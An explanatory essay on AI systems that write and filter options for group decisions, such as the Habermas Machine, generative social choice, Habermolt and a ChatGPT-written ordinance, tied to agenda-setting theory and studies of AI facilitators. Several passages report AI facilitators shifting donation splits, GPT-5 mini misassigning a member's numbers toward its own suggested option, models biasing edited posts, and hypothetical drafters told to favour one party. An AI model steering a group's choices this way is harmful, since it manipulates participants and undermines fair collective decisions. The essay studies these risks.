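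By contrast, the effects of a default or a single proposer don't depend on cycles. Oregon's voters were choosing one number, the size of a school budget, and Congress and the president were mostly arguing about one number for each agency. In both cases, the median voter's preferred policy would beat any other, but the default and the right to make the offer moved the outcome.

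## How do current AI systems draft options for groups?

Oregon's school boards and the US Congress offered one proposal at a time, but a language model can write dozens in a minute. That is far more than a group wants to read, so most AI systems for group decisions also use software to pick which drafts people see. The designs differ in who or what writes the options and chooses among them.

### The Habermas Machine

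*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presented the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for a statement a small group with differing views can endorse. One language model, the generative model, writes statements, and another, the reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with a statement, based on what that member has written.

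The groups had up to five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. A session runs as follows, with the numbers of drafts that Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, report:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The generative model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
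3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16. The system applies Schulze's voting rule to the predicted rankings, keeps the winner and discards the rest.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners.
5. The members rank these four, and Schulze's rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a critique of the chosen statement. The generative model writes revised statements in response, the system filters them in the same way, and the members rank the survivors.
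7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the first round, the system writes 64 drafts and shows the group four, which it chooses through a simulated election without any votes from members.

Other statements never get that far because the generative model doesn't write them. Suppose 1% of the drafts it would write on a question propose a certain compromise. If it writes each draft independently, the chance that at least one of the 64 drafts proposes the compromise is about 47%. The chance would be about 96% if 5% of its drafts proposed the compromise, and about 6% if 0.1% did. How much the group would like the compromise affects these chances only to the extent that the model has learned in training to write popular statements.

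The simulated election can also go wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben would prefer draft P to draft Q, and Cara would prefer Q. P should win by two votes to one, but if the reward model wrongly predicts that Ben prefers Q, Q wins and the councillors never see P. Running the process four times helps if the errors are random, but if the model makes the same mistake about Ben every time, it affects all four finalists. Errors may also be more common for people who write in non-standard English, since language models can be worse at predicting their preferences.

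The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to how highly groups rated the statements, so dropping it would not be an easy fix.

Tessler and colleagues report that participants in their experiments, 5,734 in all, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. This is good evidence that the system writes better statements than a person doing the same job, but not that the four finalists included the draft each group would have liked best. Members can use their critiques to ask for something that is missing, but the generative model also writes the revisions.

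Chooi and colleagues doubt that Schulze's rule is suitable, because it follows majorities and can choose a statement that a large minority detests. They propose giving every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other statements the model would write. That share must exceed 100% minus the coalition's share of the group, plus a small tolerance.

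Suppose the model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, and 51 people out of 100 slightly prefer the insult. The insult wins under Schulze's rule. With the veto, the other 49 can block it, because they prefer 99% of the model's output to it and blocking requires only a little more than 51%.

However, the veto's strength depends on the drafter. If someone changes the model's instructions so that 60% of its drafts are insulting and only 40% are neutral, the 49 can no longer block every insult. Chooi and colleagues accept that the veto works only if voters find the model's mix of drafts broadly acceptable.

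### Every possible statement as a candidate

The Habermas Machine tries to find one statement for everybody. The process that Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose produces a short list, or slate, on which different groups of participants can each have a statement of their own. Any well-formed statement on the topic is a candidate. Nobody could list them all, so the process reaches them through two kinds of request to a language model:

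- A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular participant would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query takes a set of participants and a number *r*, and returns the statement with the highest possible *r*-th best rating from that set.

Suppose 100 people want a slate of five statements, so that each represents 20 people. The process searches for the statement that some group of 20 rates most highly, judged by the lowest rating in the group. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside its 20 strongest supporters, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

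If both queries work perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 or more people all rate the same other statement at, say, 5 or higher while each being matched to a statement they rate below 5. The same holds for any other rating level.

To prove this, suppose 20 people all rate some missing statement at 5 or higher, and consider the round in which the process first set aside one of them. All 20 were still available, so the generative query returned a statement that at least 20 available people rate at 5 or higher. The process then matched it to 20 such people, including a member of the group, so the group's complaint fails.

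Ordinary voting rules consider only the options on a list, but this guarantee also covers statements that nobody has written, because the theorem assumes that the generative query searches every possible statement. The power to exclude options therefore lies in the query rather than the list.

The guarantee also fails if each query covers too few people. With 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. The proof uses contrived preferences, in which every small set of people has a statement that appeals only to them. Fish and colleagues show that if opinions have a simpler structure, a query can use a random sample of participants, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

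### What happens when the queries make mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives imperfect queries. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length, so a longer statement needs more supporters. Four numbers describe the errors:

- *β* is the largest error in a predicted rating.
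- *γ* is the share of the best available support that the generated statement achieves. If the best statement would have 40 supporters and the model finds one with 20, *γ* is ½.
- *δ* is how far the supporters' ratings may fall short of the level requested.
- *μ* covers the model's habit of writing less than the word limit allows. If it searches only among statements up to half the permitted length, *μ* is ½.

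A group can then be sure of representation only if it is 1/(*γμ*) times larger than before. Even then, its members may all get statements that fall up to 2*β* + *δ* short of the level they could have agreed on. For example, if predictions are never off by more than one level, the generative query finds half the possible support, and there are no other errors, a group needs 40 members instead of 20 to be covered, and its statements may fall short by up to two levels. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on the 2*β* + *δ* bound.

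The prediction error is fairly easy to study. Fish and colleagues had 100 people rate five statements on abortion policy on a seven-point scale, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These figures are encouraging, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide.

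*γ* is much harder to measure, because that requires comparing the model's statement with the best one it could have written, which nobody has. The generative query also seems to be the weaker part. When Fish and colleagues first tried a single request, the model wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at finding people who could agree. They therefore had the model score every participant on 50 points drawn from the participants' own answers, and used standard clustering methods to form the groups. The clustering therefore helps decide who gets a statement written for them.

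Fish and colleagues then ran the full process on the abortion survey, reducing the 100 participants' views to five statements. They matched a new sample of 100 US residents to the statements, 20 to each. Of the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". The original participants never voted on the five statements, because the model predicted their ratings.

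Boehmer and colleagues' version, PROSE, drafts statements in several ways and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a separate GPT-4o procedure scored the results in place of people. They also drew 100 statements that PROSE had written and counted how many would have given some group a valid complaint about the final slate. Between 5% and 19% did, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods. Because PROSE wrote all the statements drawn, the test can't find a group whose best statement PROSE never wrote.

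### Agents that write the options and vote on them

*Habermolt* describes a public platform that spreads the drafting among many AI agents. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a file of their views. It can join deliberations on a schedule without asking the user first. In each one, it writes an opinion for its user, reads the other opinions, adds a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and ranks all the candidates. The platform uses Schulze's rule to pick the current consensus statement and recalculates it whenever something changes.

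No person has to read any of the candidates. Users can edit everything their agent has written, but only eight of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform had ever revised one.

Opinions from many authors may vary less than one would expect from the number of authors. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average textual similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The platform's standard instructions also influence the vote directly by telling agents to rank vague statements low.

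The platform's developers compared their method with nine alternatives on ten deliberations, using one OpenAI and one Anthropic language model as judges. For representativeness, a judge read a user's profile and opinion and chose whether a method's statement or a baseline statement suited that user better, so the baseline scores 50% by definition. Actionability runs from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for text that reads like drafted legislation. Each cell gives the OpenAI judge's score first.

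| Who writes the candidates | Who chooses | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, basic instructions (baseline) | nobody, as there is one draft | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | nobody | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, told to take a strong position | nobody | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Users' agents (the platform's method) | agents rank, Schulze's rule | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
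| Users' agents | same rankings, different count | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, 15 different policy directions | agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model, 15 strong positions | agents rank | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents, each starting from its user's opinion | agents rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Agents, each starting from its user's opinion | agents pick three, a model picks one | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
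| Agents, each starting from its user's opinion | a model picks the most contestable | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

The platform's method scored as the most representative, and the single model told to be specific scored as the most actionable. The developers conclude that the two goals conflict, since a statement that names an actor and a deadline takes a position that some participants won't share. The OpenAI judge's scores support this strongly, but the Anthropic judge's support it only weakly, because its scores for the specific statements were just six points lower on representativeness and nearly twice as high on actionability. No users took part in the judging, so it's unclear which judge's scores were closer to their views. The platform's statements also had an advantage because they developed over weeks, while the other methods produced theirs in a single run.

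The top two rows use the same model and the same opinions, but telling the model to be specific roughly doubled actionability. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore decide whether a group gets a general principle or a specific policy.

The developers had worried that agents would distort their statements to win, since the same agents write and vote, but there is no sign of this in the scores. When one model wrote 15 drafts and the agents only ranked them, the winning statement scored below the baseline on representativeness under both judges. This comparison doesn't show how easily someone could steer either method.

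### Participants who write the options

On Polis, an online platform that predates these systems, participants themselves write short statements on a policy question and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that win support across the groups. Boehmer and colleagues note that Taiwan and Australia, among others, have used Polis in national policymaking, and that the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding.

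*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares platforms such as Polis with newer designs by where their statements and ratings come from. On Polis, people write the statements and vote on them, and an algorithm looks for patterns in the votes. In the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, a language model writes the statements and predicts the ratings used to choose between them. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools can help a public understand itself, but they warn strongly against using them to make binding decisions.

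Polis's report can only include statements that somebody submitted, so a compromise that no participant thinks of can't appear. Organizers also have to moderate the submissions, which the platform's founder, Colin Megill, has described as labour-intensive. Participants generally vote on only some of the statements, so it matters which ones the software shows them.

*Agora* presents a teaching tool in which people write policy proposals and a model predicts how much support they would get. For a proposal on the minimum wage, for example, the model estimates how far each of 90 interviewees would support it, based on their interview transcripts. The user then revises the text and tries again. On average, the model's predictions matched the positions the interviewees had already given 82% of the time. The model influences the text even though a person writes every word, because users who want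 a higher score drop whatever it predicts people will dislike. A trial with 44 students offered a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most predicted support.

### A law written by ChatGPT

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had requested the text, submitted it without telling his colleagues where it came from. He later told the Associated Press that the council would not even have voted on it if he had told them.

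Rosário held most of the agenda power in this case. He chose the subject and decided to bring it to a vote, and the council could have kept the existing rules by voting no. ChatGPT supplied the wording, including any details he hadn't specified. A council that doesn't know a machine wrote the text has no particular reason to check those details, though a unanimous vote on a popular measure is a weak test of whether this matters.

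### The designs and the four levers

Unlike Rosário's colleagues, members of a Habermas Machine group have no default to fall back on, because they rank four statements and one of them always wins. Romer and Rosenthal's setter had to offer the median voter something no worse than the default, but the Habermas Machine's drafts don't have to meet that requirement. Its developers wanted statements that people would endorse, so the lack of a default matters little as long as nobody acts on the result. It would matter more if a council adopted the winning text as policy.

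| Design | Menu | Order and form of votes | Default | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | a model writes the drafts, and predicted votes cut 64 to four | members rank all four at once, then compare the first winner with the revised one | none, since one statement always wins | the organizer sets the question |
| Generative social choice | a model writes the drafts, and predicted ratings choose the slate | statements join the slate one at a time, each setting aside the people it represents | none, since the process always fills the slate | the organizer sets the question and the size of the slate |
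| Habermolt | users' agents write the statements | agents rank everything, and a new statement starts in the middle of earlier rankings | the current winner stays until the rankings change | a deliberation's creator can close it, and agents can choose which ones to join |
| Polis | participants write the statements | the software decides which statements to show | none, since the report decides nothing | the organizer sets the topic and moderates submissions |
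| Porto Alegre ordinance | ChatGPT wrote one text at a councillor's request | the council voted on the bill | existing rules | the councillor decided to submit it |

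## Have AI systems been found to steer group decisions?

At least one experiment has found that an AI system changed how groups allocated real money, although the AI controlled neither the options nor the vote. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 879 people, in groups of three, divide donations among charities. An AI facilitator joined the chat in most discussions. Some charities received more or less money when it took part, but groups agreed no more closely than without it.

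### Splitting a donation

Each group went through three rounds, with three of the nine charities in each round:

1. Each member privately divided a budget among the three charities.
2. The group discussed the split by text chat for five minutes.
3. Each member divided the budget again, and the average of the three splits became the group's decision.

In all, $7,200 went to the charities. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more weight in how the researchers shared it out.

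The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models given the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two sets of facilitator instructions against having no facilitator. The "summarization" facilitator recapped what members had said. The "principles" facilitator looked for signs of trouble, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and stepped in when it found one.

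| Condition | Average rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | Words written by the three members | Words written by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 100 | 579 |
| First study: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 27.9 | 122 | 226 |
| First study: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 116 | 539 |
| Second study: no facilitator | 28.9 | 134 | 0 |
| Second study: summarization | 31.8 | 128 | 186 |
| Second study: principles | 26.4 | 132 | 120 |

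Neither facilitator in the second study raised agreement significantly. Agreement had little room to rise, because members ended with identical or almost identical splits in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator.

The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarization facilitator. An average charity got a third of the budget, so the larger shift was about a sixth of an average share. Other charities' shares also rose or fell. The sums were small. If every round had counted equally, the 5.5-point drop would have cost the fund about $38 of the $6,281 that the second study gave away.

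Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study. This evidence is weaker because that study had no groups without a facilitator, so the comparison must come from outside it.

The experiment was designed mainly to measure agreement, and Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory because they did not choose the number of participants with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so they would survive a correction for 18 comparisons. But only about 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition, and members of a group mostly ended up agreeing. A test that treats a group's three members as independent therefore overstates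 the evidence. The result needs to be replicated in an experiment with steering as the main outcome.

### How a neutral facilitator can shift a split

The summarization facilitator was instructed not to suggest amounts. From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think it influenced groups by repeating members' proposals, including unusual ones. A number the facilitator restates becomes a starting point for everyone else. Allocations also tended to shift most for the charities on which unfacilitated groups varied most, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

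One transcript from the first study shows how this could happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One member wanted a 40/40/20 split. Another wanted 50/50/0 but said he could easily change. Gemini restated both splits, and the first member then said he could accept 50/50 too. Gemini proposed 50/50/0 and asked the members to confirm it one by one, and they all did. The group might have chosen this split anyway, since all three had favoured animals from the start and Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small share for the orphans.

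In another group, GPT-5 mini went further and wrote a menu. Before anyone had proposed a split among rainforest protection, village children and aid to Sudan, it offered 33/33/34, 20/30/50 and 40/40/20 as "reasonable starting options". Near the end, a member asked for "40-40-20", with the 20 for the rainforest. The facilitator instead gave the rainforest 40 and Sudan 20, as in its own third option, and proposed the resulting average, 21/34/45, as a compromise. With the member's numbers assigned correctly, the average would have been 14/34/52. Time ran out before the group agreed on anything, but accepting the compromise would have moved seven points from Sudan to the rainforest by mistake.

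### Why participants liked it

Participants in the second study were significantly more likely to prefer a discussion with a facilitator than one without. Many said the AI made sure everyone was heard, but in the transcripts, members' contributions were about as unequal as before and people sent slightly fewer messages. In the first study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which wrote more than twice as much as Claude.

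Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more when the facilitator steered, but the evidence for this is thin. None of the survey questions they list is about trust. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction, how far they felt heard and how well the group worked, and these ratings were between 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator. The data do show that people preferred a process that shifted some outcomes, but they had no way to notice the shift because no group discussed the same charities twice.

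### Decisions with a right answer

We can't tell from the charity study whether the facilitators made decisions worse, because nobody can say what the correct donation to the Global Fund for Women was. Other experiments use a "hidden profile" task, in which one option is best but each member knows only some of the facts, so the group must pool them to find it. Groups often fail to do this.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university job. In some groups an AI facilitator wrote to everyone, and in others it messaged each member privately. The facilitator could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too early. It didn't know the candidates' ratings.

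| Condition | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

This large improvement shows that influence over a discussion can help a group, but part of it may come from the scoring. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Persuading a single dissenter would therefore raise the score even if the other two members judged no better than before.

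*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that an AI facilitator helped groups make better decisions. In the study, 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event with no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator (GPT-4o). Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help, but only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups with no help and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences could be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with the AI lowering the share of groups that chose the best city by as much as about 23 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6.

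Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons it mentioned. With this method, 63% of groups with the AI and 60% of groups with no help would have picked the best city. Many groups mentioned enough information to identify the best city but chose another.

A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. In the city task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, so each group began with a false majority. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so there was no majority to overturn. The facilitators also differed. GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds in the city task, while the GPT-5 facilitator in the hiring task wrote only when it judged that a message would help. The GPT-5 facilitator could also argue against an early consensus. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

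An AI that supports one side may also have little effect on who wins. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), senior members tended to prefer safe options and junior members riskier ones, and an AI helped the juniors argue their case. About 80% of the decisions still matched the seniors' preferences. Juniors were somewhat more satisfied when the AI made counterarguments, but found the task more tiring when it passed on their messages.

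AI influence on individuals is better documented than its influence on groups. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Reassuringly, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue with one another and question experts. But the spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and not after the AI chats. Participants also chatted with the AI privately and did not deliberate or vote as a group.

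### Bias in the drafted text

An AI drafter also influences a group through its wording. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on 13 contested topics, starting from human-written text and preserving its meaning. They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the versions.

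The models shifted the texts in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies shifted the texts in largely similar directions, so a group could not count on a second model to cancel the bias of the first. A model's stated opinion on a topic predicted the direction of its shift only moderately well. For example, models expressed a favourable view of atheism when asked directly but made people's posts about it less favourable.

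The scores come from software that compares a text with examples for and against, so a change of style could look like a change of opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked this by adding political viewpoints to the instructions. As the viewpoints became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore seem to track opinion and not just style.

They also modelled what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Let *λ* be the weight each person gives to their original view, and let the AI move each post a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards a position it treats as neutral. If everybody uses the AI and people influence one another equally, the shift in average opinion equals the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

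(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose people give their original view a weight of 0.2 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way. The multiplier is then 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The shift grows because people adjust to posts the AI has already edited, then write new posts that it edits again. In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, with 60% of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The study simulated people's opinions and didn't measure whether any real group changed its mind.

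A single instruction can also bias an AI system. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed the instruction to offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the imbalance was no longer statistically significant.

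Many AI drafters summarize members' opinions before writing any options, so this kind of bias could enter at that stage. If it moved every draft in the same direction, members could not correct it by ranking the drafts.

### Lists of near-identical options

A long list offers little choice if the options are alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves on open-ended questions, and that different models often give strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity of answers from 23 models in 13 languages, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Two answers from the same model scored 0.857 on average, two from different models 0.750, and answers by different people about 0.66. Asking several models therefore gives more variety than asking one model repeatedly, but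 less than asking several people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'.

Models reduce the less common kinds of option most. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared maths problems written by teachers and other people with problems from six models. Computation tasks made up about 49% of the human problems and 81% of the models'. Tasks that involve analysing something and tasks that involve connecting ideas each made up less than 1% of the models' problems.

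The effect on a short list is larger than these percentages suggest. If someone draws four problems at random from the human set, the chance that all four are computing tasks is about 6%, compared with about 43% for the models' set. Policy options differ from maths problems, and the share would vary by topic, but a group that gets four AI drafts could easily face four versions of the most common idea.

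In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, made a pool of AI-written metaphors more varied, but the pool was still less varied than the human pools and became less coherent. Human input seems to work better. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas using a score on which lower means more varied. People's ideas scored 0.227. Ideas from an AI agent that refined its suggestions twice scored 0.426, while those from an agent working on a problem that a person had picked scored 0.262, close to the human level.

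### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests control of a menu. Members of the charity groups could choose any split, whatever the facilitator suggested. The hiring and city groups had three fixed options. The studies of bias and similarity examined texts without asking a group to choose among them. The comparison of drafting methods in *Habermolt* comes closest, but it had no human voters or judges.

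No published experiment appears to have given human groups AI-written lists that differ only in their options or order. Plott and Levine's laboratory experiments on agendas would be easy to adapt. Experimenters could use payments to set each member's preferences, tell an AI to write a list that favours one member, and compare the group's choice with the choice from a list the AI wrote without that instruction.

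The councillors' library and road budgets would suit such a test, because two lists that both looked complete led to different winners. The experiment would show whether an AI can find a list that looks complete but changes the winner without help, and whether the members notice that the central compromise is missing.

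## Which of the classic results apply to an AI that drafts the options?

Even without such an experiment, the theorems about agenda setters apply to any AI drafter that meets their conditions, because none of them requires the setter to be a person. Control of the list carries over most easily, since it requires only that nobody else can add options the drafter leaves out.

| Source of power | What it requires | When an AI drafter has it |
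|---|---|---|
| Leaving options off the list | nobody else can add them | whenever only a model writes the options |
| One final offer (Romer and Rosenthal) | sole right to propose, no amendments, knowledge of voters' limits, a default they dislike | when a model writes one text for a yes-or-no vote and rejecting it is costly |
| A long path of majority votes (McKelvey) | two or more issues, no Condorcet winner, many votes, voters who don't look ahead | rarely with people, who won't sit through the votes, but more easily if software agents vote for them |
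| The order of votes on a fixed list | control of the order, and usually a majority cycle | only if the software also schedules the votes |
| Adapting each proposal to the last vote (Ali and colleagues) | sole right to propose, known preferences, a known last round | when the model drafts again after each vote and everyone knows when the voting ends |

### Who else can propose?

The rules around a model determine whether it has the sole right to propose. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to giving a model that right. Each person has an AI agent that interviews them and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, writes a new draft after each round. The agents can argue about the draft, but only the Policy Writer changes it. Their criticism is weaker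 than a right to amend, because they can't put a rival text to a vote.

In one version, the agents divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the final split matched the one that person wanted. Someone who wanted 40/30/20/10 and got 25/25/25/25 would score 80 out of 100, because the two budgets agree on 80% of the money. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. Agents who spoke later also had more influence, so anyone who sets the speaking order has a small amount of agenda-setting power.

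Gemini 3.6 Flash was the Policy Writer throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much a different writer, or the same one with different instructions, would have changed the budgets.

### Better predictions, bolder proposals

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter knows the largest proposal that will pass. Few human chairs do, but AI drafters can come closer to knowing it, because members often write down their opinions for the AI before it drafts anything.

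The library director's problem shows how much a prediction can help an agenda setter. When the median voter's ideal budget was equally likely to be 30 or 50 and the default was 0, she averaged 60 without knowing the ideal and 80 if she knew it. If a model predicts the ideal correctly 80% of the time, she proposes 60 when it predicts 30, which passes either way, and 100 when it predicts 50, which passes four times out of five. Her average rises to 70, half the gain from perfect knowledge, but there is a 10% chance that the library gets nothing. Below 60% accuracy, the prediction is useless to her.

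A system can also ask people directly what they would accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies stakeholders who answer only "accept" or "reject" when shown possible deployments of an AI system. The aim is to find a deployment that all of them accept, or show that none exists. But a setter can use the same kind of answer to find the limit of what someone will accept. If that limit is a whole number from 0 to 100, seven yes-or-no questions are enough.

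People who realize this have a reason to exaggerate. But in the budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues found that telling an agent to exaggerate its numbers helped less than having it state them plainly.

### A lean is not a strategy

Every agenda setter in the classic models prefers some outcomes to others. A language model that tries only to write what members want has no such preference, and its mistakes may not favor any particular outcome. The result can still be arbitrary, since a second run might produce a different list of options, but nobody chose the list to get that result.

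Both an operator's instructions and the way a company builds the model can supply a goal. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people usually make the decisions that shape an AI system, including how to collect and label data and what to train the system to do.

A consistent lean has some of the same effects as a goal, but it doesn't make a drafter strategic. Suppose the median voter, Ben, wants a library budget of 40, and a model always proposes 55 because it tends to write generous budgets.

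| Default | Budget with a strategic director | Budget with the leaning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 55 |
| 25 | 55 | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 (proposal fails) |

The director exploits a bad default and the model doesn't, so we might tell them apart by changing the default in the instructions and seeing whether the drafts change.

An AI drafter's bias may still do more damage overall, because the same model can serve thousands of groups. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a similar point about summaries in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They expect human summarizers' biases to cancel out over enough cases, whereas one model's bias can spread through all of them.

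### Rounds, deadlines and defaults

A chair who adapts to each vote has to write a new proposal after each one, which takes a person days but a model seconds. When a model does the drafting, the main limit is how many rounds of voting people will put up with, and that limit disappears if software agents vote for them, as on Habermolt.

Ali and colleagues' setter also relies on a last round that everybody knows about. Many AI systems have one because their designers chose the number of rounds. The Habermas Machine, for example, stops after one revision. Habermolt has no last round, so its users may keep some of the protection found in Diermeier and Fong's model, where legislators refuse to strip a colleague because they might be next.

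Software could also make threats more believable. In one version of the four-project example, the chair failed to get the unheated pool because nobody believed she would propose the park instead of the library. An operator can solve that problem by publishing a fixed agenda and letting a program run it. The operator can also let the program adapt when that works better.

The model usually doesn't choose the default, but using it can make the default worse. If a council lays off the staff who wrote its budget, rejecting the AI's draft may leave it with no budget for months. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions that stakeholders should influence, and the first is whether to use AI for a task at all.

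### Options that come with a proof

Some researchers want AI systems to act only in ways proved safe. A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification if the world model is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

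The British research funder ARIA has committed £59 million to the idea. The call for proposals in its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that contains a world model and specifications, along with AI components that propose policies and generate the guarantees. ARIA sought proposals on how stakeholders could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on how to explore the Pareto frontier and find a policy that implements a bargaining solution, a formula that selects one point on the frontier. ARIA evidently did not expect safety alone to determine which policy to choose.

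ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has since shifted its focus to tools for formal verification and to cybersecurity. Its director, Nora Ammann, explains in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still lists the aggregation of stakeholders' preferences as an open problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper from an ARIA-funded project on that problem, treats collective consent as a problem of social choice. No group appears to have voted on a menu of formally verified policies, so what follows is theory.

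### A verified split

Suppose an AI system runs a local power grid, and Ann, Ben and Cara represent three districts that must share 100 units of power. Each wants as much as possible for their own district. The specification requires the grid to stay stable, and the verifier has a valid proof of stability for every split. Every split is also efficient, because no district can gain unless another loses. If the three reject the AI's proposal, an older controller takes over and gives each district 10 units, wasting the other 70.

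The system drafts one split for a yes-or-no vote, and its operator has told it to favour Ann. If all three must agree, it proposes 80 for Ann and 10 each for Ben and Cara, who do no better by refusing. If two votes are enough, it needs only one besides Ann's, so it proposes 90, 10, 0. (If Ben and Cara would vote no when indifferent, it would have to offer them one unit more.)

| Default for each district | Split under unanimity | Split under majority rule |
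|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 90, 10, 0 |
| 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 80, 20, 0 |
| 30 | 40, 30, 30 | 70, 30, 0 |

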